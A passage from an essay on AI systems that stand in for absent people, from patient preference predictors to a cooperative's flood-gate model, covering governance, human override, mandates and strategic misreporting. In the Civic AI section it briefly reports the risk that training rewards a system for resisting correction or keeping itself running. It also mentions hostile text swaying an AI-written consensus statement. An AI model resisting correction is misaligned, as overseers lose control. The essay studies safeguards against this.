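In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed using a language model instead. They would fine-tune it on material from the patient's own life, such as emails, medical records and interviews, so the prediction reflects the person and not just people like them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they acknowledge they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

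Earp and colleagues argue that such a tool should be compared with what happens now, and that no surrogate can offer the certainty some critics want before anyone uses one. They think a model only as accurate as a relative could still help, because it might answer faster, ease the relative's burden, and give some guidance for patients who have no one. They would normally use it alongside relatives and doctors.

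Tests of language models on related tasks have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. It was right 70.5 per cent of the time when given 28 of a patient's other choices. The researchers generated the 50 synthetic patients from real patients' answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. A group with a well-defined list of options may not need a language model.

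In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people described their values to an agent built on GPT-4o, then said whether they would want CPR in five scenarios. The agent's recommendations matched 56 of their 75 choices, or 75 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53. After seeing the recommendations, people agreed with 65 of them, or 86.7 per cent. This is the most encouraging figure, but it includes nine cases in which people had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended.

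In those nine cases, people may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or the agent may have persuaded them without teaching them anything. An unconscious patient or a sleeping household has no chance to reconsider. A tool that people consult beforehand would at least let them object. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, now describes the language-model predictor that the project aims to build as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people apply their values to medical decisions.

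Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, proposes replacing the prediction with a search tool that shows relevant passages from the patient's records word for word, with the date and context, and leaves the decision to the relatives and doctors. She argues that if the records contain a clear statement about the treatment, the family should read it. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with general patterns and make the result look personal. The engineer could use a similar tool to read what the fishing families wrote about silt. But much evidence is relevant without being decisive, and a hundred households' scattered remarks would be hard to weigh in twenty minutes. A predicted vote with the most relevant passages attached would probably help the engineer more than either alone.

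As of October 2025, no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, according to experts interviewed for the Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. The researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was preparing to test models on patient data from Harborview, an American hospital. The article reports that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it.

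### How a group differs from a patient

A group can test its model far more easily. The cooperative's members are only asleep, so they can say the next morning whether they accept what the model did. They can also compare its predictions with their own votes on other questions.

In other respects, a group is harder to decide for than a single patient. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should follow that decision. The factual question usually has an answer for a single patient, even if nobody can find it, but when a hundred households disagree, the answer also depends on the voting rule.

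The moral case for following a group's wishes is also weaker than the case for following a patient's. Following a patient's wishes respects her authority over her own body. If the farmers would vote to open the gate, following their wishes puts silt on the fishing families' oyster beds. Correctly predicting the majority's vote gives those families no comparable reason to accept the loss.

Even in medicine, people may care about who decides as well as how accurate the decision is. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using a predictor. But a common view among them was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, even over the patient's preferences. Shalowitz and colleagues had already asked whether it matters more which treatment a patient receives or who chooses it. Who chooses may matter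 even more for the cooperative, because that person or machine also decides which members bear the loss.

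## Who authorises the model, corrects it and answers for its mistakes?

When a group model opens the flood gate halfway, the lowest farms and the fishing families bear the loss. If a correct prediction doesn't give the model the right to impose that loss, as supporters of the fourth view argue, the members have to grant that right. They could do so by a vote at the spring meeting. The vote would have to settle who counts as a member, which answers the model may use, which aggregation rule it applies and how members can take the power back. It would also have to name the people who are responsible for the model's mistakes, because the model can't compensate anyone for losses such as dead oysters.

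### Who belongs to the group

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes several groups that AI researchers treat as "the public". Some researchers study users, for example by reading Reddit posts about ChatGPT. In the cooperative, the users are the engineer and the board, who may care mostly about whether the screen is easy to read at 3 a.m.

Others recruit study participants or poll respondents, who correspond to the households that returned the questionnaire. Dai points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Asking a different group of people can also reverse the result. In polls that a speaker presented at Dai's workshop, AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

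A third approach is to let anyone submit a report. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose combining such reports to evaluate AI systems already in use. A seasonal worker whose hut shook when the gate last opened could report the shaking without belonging to the cooperative. Such reports are useful for finding problems nobody thought to ask about, but they can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

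*Experimental Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies a debate from the 1920s to AI. The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could direct complicated public affairs. The philosopher John Dewey thought a public consisted of everyone seriously affected, even indirectly, by other people's dealings. By Dewey's test, the workers in the huts are part of the public for decisions about the gate. The cooperative could give them a say in reviewing the model without giving them a vote on irrigation fees.

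### Asking members and giving them power

A board can consult everyone and still ignore what they say. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from 0 to 5 to measure how much power an authority has handed over. The examples in the table apply these levels to the cooperative's flood rules.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Flood rules |
|---|---|---|
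| 0 | Nothing | The board writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs | The board asks members for their views, then writes the rules |
| 2 | Specifies | A members' panel writes the rules, and the board can veto them only on grounds fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The panel's rules take effect without a veto |
| 4 | Initiates | A binding panel meets automatically after every flood |
| 5 | Governs itself | Members also decide when and how such panels meet |

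Ovadya and colleagues place *Collective Constitutional AI* at level 1, because the public's principles informed Anthropic without binding it. The project could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria for editing and accepting the public's statements beforehand, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt the result. OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec also looks like level 1, since the company chose which proposals to adopt.

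Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, reaches level 4 for individual posts. Its advice on general policy is not binding and stays at level 1. The levels measure only the transfer of power, so a body can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, for example. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether the people deciding are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Giving more power to a process that fails these tests may only bind everyone to a bad decision.

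They think the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the drawbacks. One of their examples is an AI system that plays a significant role in running large-scale infrastructure. The flood gate is much smaller, but households along the river can't opt out of its effects.

A predicted vote is hard to place on this scale. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process by a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, but the members don't participate on the night of a flood. Any equality has to come from the spring meeting, where they choose the data and the rule. The farms have a majority there too, so the cooperative might require the support of each of its three groups before giving the model any power.

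Withdrawing consent is also harder for one household than for the whole group. A fishing family can ask the contractor to delete its answers, but the gate will still send silt onto its beds. If the model stops counting that family, its withdrawal only weakens the position of the other nine families. Members therefore need a way to end the arrangement together as well as to remove their own data. The scale allows for this, since an authority can make a process binding for a limited period, such as two years.

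### AI representatives for shareholders

Companies already let one person vote on another's behalf. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes, usually with little idea of what the investors want. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor an AI representative, which they think would be a good test for using such representatives elsewhere.

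Since 2021, large fund managers have tried the simpler remedy of letting investors choose a ready-made voting policy, such as one that stresses environmental goals or follows religious guidelines. Only 2 per cent of eligible investors signed up for Vanguard's pilot. Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would discuss voting policy and write guidelines for the managers. An assembly can deliberate properly, but it would leave out nearly all investors.

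Under the AI proposal, investors answer questions about their background and views, explain some answers in their own words, and update them over time. A language model then estimates the probability that each investor would support a given proposal. The fund adds up the estimates, weighted by money:

support = Σ vᵢ πᵢ

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the money in the fund and πᵢ is the estimated probability that the investor supports the proposal. Suppose three investors hold 55, 25 and 20 per cent of a fund. The model estimates a 40 per cent chance that the first supports a proposal and a 90 per cent chance for each of the others. Support is then 62.5 per cent. But Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each estimate to a yes or a no before adding, which reduces support to 45 per cent. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would vote yes by the first method and no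 by the second, so investors who authorise the model should know which method the fund uses.

The representative would notify its investor of each vote and explain it, and the investor could correct any misunderstanding. This may not work well, because a model's stated reasons are often not what drove its choice, and on *Habermolt* few users ever revised an opinion their agent had written. The law is also unclear about who is responsible when an AI representative misstates an investor's wishes, because financial regulation was designed for human decision-makers. Fulay and colleagues worry that investors would pay even less attention to companies than they do now, although most investors vote so rarely that a representative could still increase their influence. The plan is still a proposal, and Fulay and colleagues want researchers to compare predictions with investors' actual choices and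 then run pilots with fund managers.

The cooperative can borrow only part of this. Its members are equal, whereas a fund weights votes by wealth, and an investor who dislikes the result can sell. The cooperative would also have to choose a default. If its model acted only for households that signed up, and they did so at Vanguard's rate of 2 per cent, it would act for two households. Acting for everyone who didn't object would mean treating silence as consent.

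### Systems that a community can switch off

Contracts and votes give a community little control over a model if the only working copy is on the contractor's server. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, want many small systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". *6-Pack of Care* calls each one a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. Tang describes a Kami as running on an ordinary laptop and keeping its memory and record of sources with the people it serves. They can replace the underlying language model, so they are not locked in to one supplier.

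Civic AI's *Pack 6* has unusually specific rules for ending a system. It calls for a contract that names who may shut the system down, sets a date for review or closure, and limits the computing power it uses and the data it keeps. The system may not take on new tasks without fresh authority and local consent. When it closes, its institutional records, but not private conversations, pass to a successor. The community must still be able to leave in practice, which for the cooperative means having an engineer who can still set the gate without the model.

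Civic AI proposes that existing local bodies hold real power over these systems. A trade union, for instance, could veto changes to a triage system that its members work alongside. The paper also warns that limits on a running system come too late if training rewarded the system for resisting correction or keeping itself running, so communities should help write the tests the system has to pass.

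Civic AI concedes that useful systems often become permanent, and that there is no known working example yet of one part of its design, a mechanism for paying communities for their knowledge. Tang and Green add that running a system locally does not prove that the community controls it. In the cooperative, for example, a system running on a laptop in the board's office might serve only the board.

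Local systems can also conflict. Hu (2026) ran a design workshop in which fifteen participants imagined an AI steward for every shared resource. They foresaw conflicts between stewards where the resources overlapped. In heavy rain, a steward for the fishery and another for the gate would reach opposing decisions, and the cooperative would still need people with the authority to choose between them.

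### Conditions for using a simulation

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) begin *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* by warning that an accurate model can be as harmful as a bad one. A simulation of a crowd can improve an evacuation plan or help an attacker cause the most disruption. Similarly, a model that predicts the fishing families' reactions could help the board treat them fairly, or help it find the smallest payment they would accept for ruined beds.

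Their first condition is that officials must not treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical findings. The historical data may reflect unfair treatment, and a doubtful prediction can become the accepted baseline once it enters the official record. If the farms had always outvoted the fishing families, a model trained on old decisions could show opening the gate as the cooperative's "normal" choice.

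The second is that people must take part in simulations of themselves. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, compare its results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest how others interpret it. Luo and colleagues count any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. That goes a little far, since communities can be wrong about facts, as when a farmer wrongly thinks silt clears in a month. But it usefully makes the developers responsible for explaining any divergence.

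The third condition is accountability. Without it, the developer, the official who commissioned the simulation and the official who acted on it can each blame the others. Luo and colleagues point out that American discrimination law requires a traceable decision by an identifiable person or body, which a simulation with undisclosed design choices doesn't provide. They want the public record to name who made each important choice. They also propose that whoever commissions a simulation should not control the checks on it, and that affected people should have a defined way to challenge it. Developers would publish a report on how they built and tested the simulation, and update the report with the simulation's successes and failures in use. The paper does not test whether these proposed practices prevent harm.

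### Why members may misreport

Members may also try to manipulate the model. Suppose 34 households plan to vote for opening the gate fully, 34 for keeping it shut and 32 for opening it halfway, with a coin toss to break ties. One household in town likes halfway best and fully open least. If it votes honestly, the other two options tie and the coin toss may result in the gate opening fully. To prevent that, the household can pretend to prefer the gate shut, which then wins by 35 votes to 34.

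The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this problem is general. If a rule chooses one winner from three or more options, and every option can win under some set of votes, then someone will sometimes gain by misreporting unless one member always gets their way. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people have less reason to misreport when they don't know how others will vote or which rule applies, but that a designer can't count on their ignorance. The cooperative's members answer the questionnaire without knowing what the next flood will be like, but a fishing family can still guess that it should exaggerate its fear of silt.

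One exception is the median. Suppose each household names its ideal gate opening as a percentage, and the engineer uses the middle answer. If 60 farms say 100, 30 town homes say 50 and 10 fishing families say 0, the average is 75 and the median is 100. The town homes could pull the average down to 60 by claiming to want 0, but the median would stay at 100. This protection works only if members like an opening less the further it is from their ideal. It fails in the second flood, when the fishing families would rather have the gate fully open than halfway. The median also gives the farms everything they want.

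Another exception is random dictatorship, which draws one household at random and follows its first choice. Nobody gains by lying, because a household's answer matters only if that household is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example of a method that people can't game. In the second flood, the gate would have a 60 per cent chance of opening fully, a 30 per cent chance of opening halfway and a 10 per cent chance of staying shut, and few members would want a lottery like this to decide which of them loses a living.

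Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to preference training. They show that even MaxMin-RLHF, the method meant to protect the worst-off group, gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. For another recent method, they prove that one dishonest rater can make the result almost as bad as possible. The rater gains influence over everything else by exaggerating a preference about some feature that nobody really cares about. With k raters, any method that removes every incentive to lie can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a hundredth for the cooperative. These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller.

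Their partial remedy fits separate weights for each rater, takes the median weight for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. In the earlier three-household example, the median weights are 0.6 for dry land and 0.4 for oysters, so the gate opens fully, whereas the average weights opened it halfway. The fishing family can no longer gain by exaggerating, but it also loses the influence that its real concern gave it. The method's guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, but with a flood gate, drier fields mean more silt.

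AI representatives create a subtler incentive for people to reveal too little about what they want. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) analyse a game between two people whose agents start from a general assumption about what people want. Telling an agent more brings it closer to the person's real preference, but takes effort. The decision is the average of the two agents' requests.

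Suppose the agents assume that everyone wants the gate 50 per cent open. A farmer wants 90 and a town resident wants 70. If explaining takes a certain amount of effort, the farmer tells her agent enough to move it to 80, while the resident says nothing and his agent stays at 50. The gate opens to 65 per cent, the average of the two, although it would have opened to 80 if they had both spoken for themselves. The resident ends up closer to his ideal than he would have by taking part, because the farmer's explanation raised the opening from 50 towards the 70 he wanted.

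In Chen and colleagues' model, nobody tells their agent everything. People on opposite sides of the starting assumption reveal more than people on the same side, since each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away. They prove that the decision's combined squared distance from the two people's ideals is never smaller with agents than with direct participation. Agents can still be worthwhile when taking part directly is burdensome enough. The result is purely theoretical, and it allows people to withhold information but not to lie. It suggests that a language model's default view favours members who already share it. How much other agents say, how stubborn they are and when they speak can add to that inequality.

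Hostile text can also sway a consensus statement that an AI system writes, as Gudiño-Rosero found.

### A mandate for the flood gate

The cooperative could put most of these ideas into a mandate of a page or two. The model would have power only when the river passes a certain mark and the flood plan doesn't cover the situation. It would choose among three gate positions, after excluding any that the members have forbidden, such as opening the gate while people are asleep beside the channel. Using the model for irrigation fees would require a new vote. A contractor can use simulated floods to check that the software stays within these limits, but it is harder to test whether a board would respect them in a busy year.

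A log would record the river level, the model version, each group's predicted votes, the aggregation rule and what the engineer did. Each household could see its own predicted vote, and everyone could see the totals. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) includes an accessible audit trail among its principles for American state and local agencies. *Habermolt* has tried showing people what their agents did, though it is unclear how well this works.

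The engineer would be able to stop the model. The gate could move two minutes after the model announces its decision unless she intervenes, and she would need a hand control that works without the software. Stopping the model would leave the gate shut and flood the town, so the mandate must also let her choose the gate's position herself. Of all the safeguards, giving a human the final say has the best support from research with an actual group. Participants in the Pittsburgh food study welcomed it, although a dispatcher choosing a food pantry is under far less pressure than an engineer with seventeen minutes left.

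Members would review every use of the model, whether or not the board wanted them to. Within a week, they would vote on whether the model had represented them and whether to keep it. The cooperative would count the votes of the farms, the town homes and the fishing families separately, so that the farms alone couldn't approve a decision that favoured them. Meta's Oversight Board shows that an organisation can accept binding reviews of individual decisions, though a deleted post is much easier to restore than an oyster bed.

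The mandate would expire after one flood season unless members renewed it. Legislatures have long put expiry dates on emergency powers, but have often renewed the powers with little debate. The engineer should practise every year setting the gate without the model, so that refusing to renew remains a realistic choice. No group seems to have tried all five safeguards together on a decision it couldn't undo.

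The mandate would also divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. The board would answer for the limits it proposed, the contractor for a model that didn't work as described, and the engineer for ignoring a clear warning. Even if all three did their jobs, the model might still be wrong about what the members want. In that case the whole cooperative should compensate the households that lost, because its members voted to take the risk.
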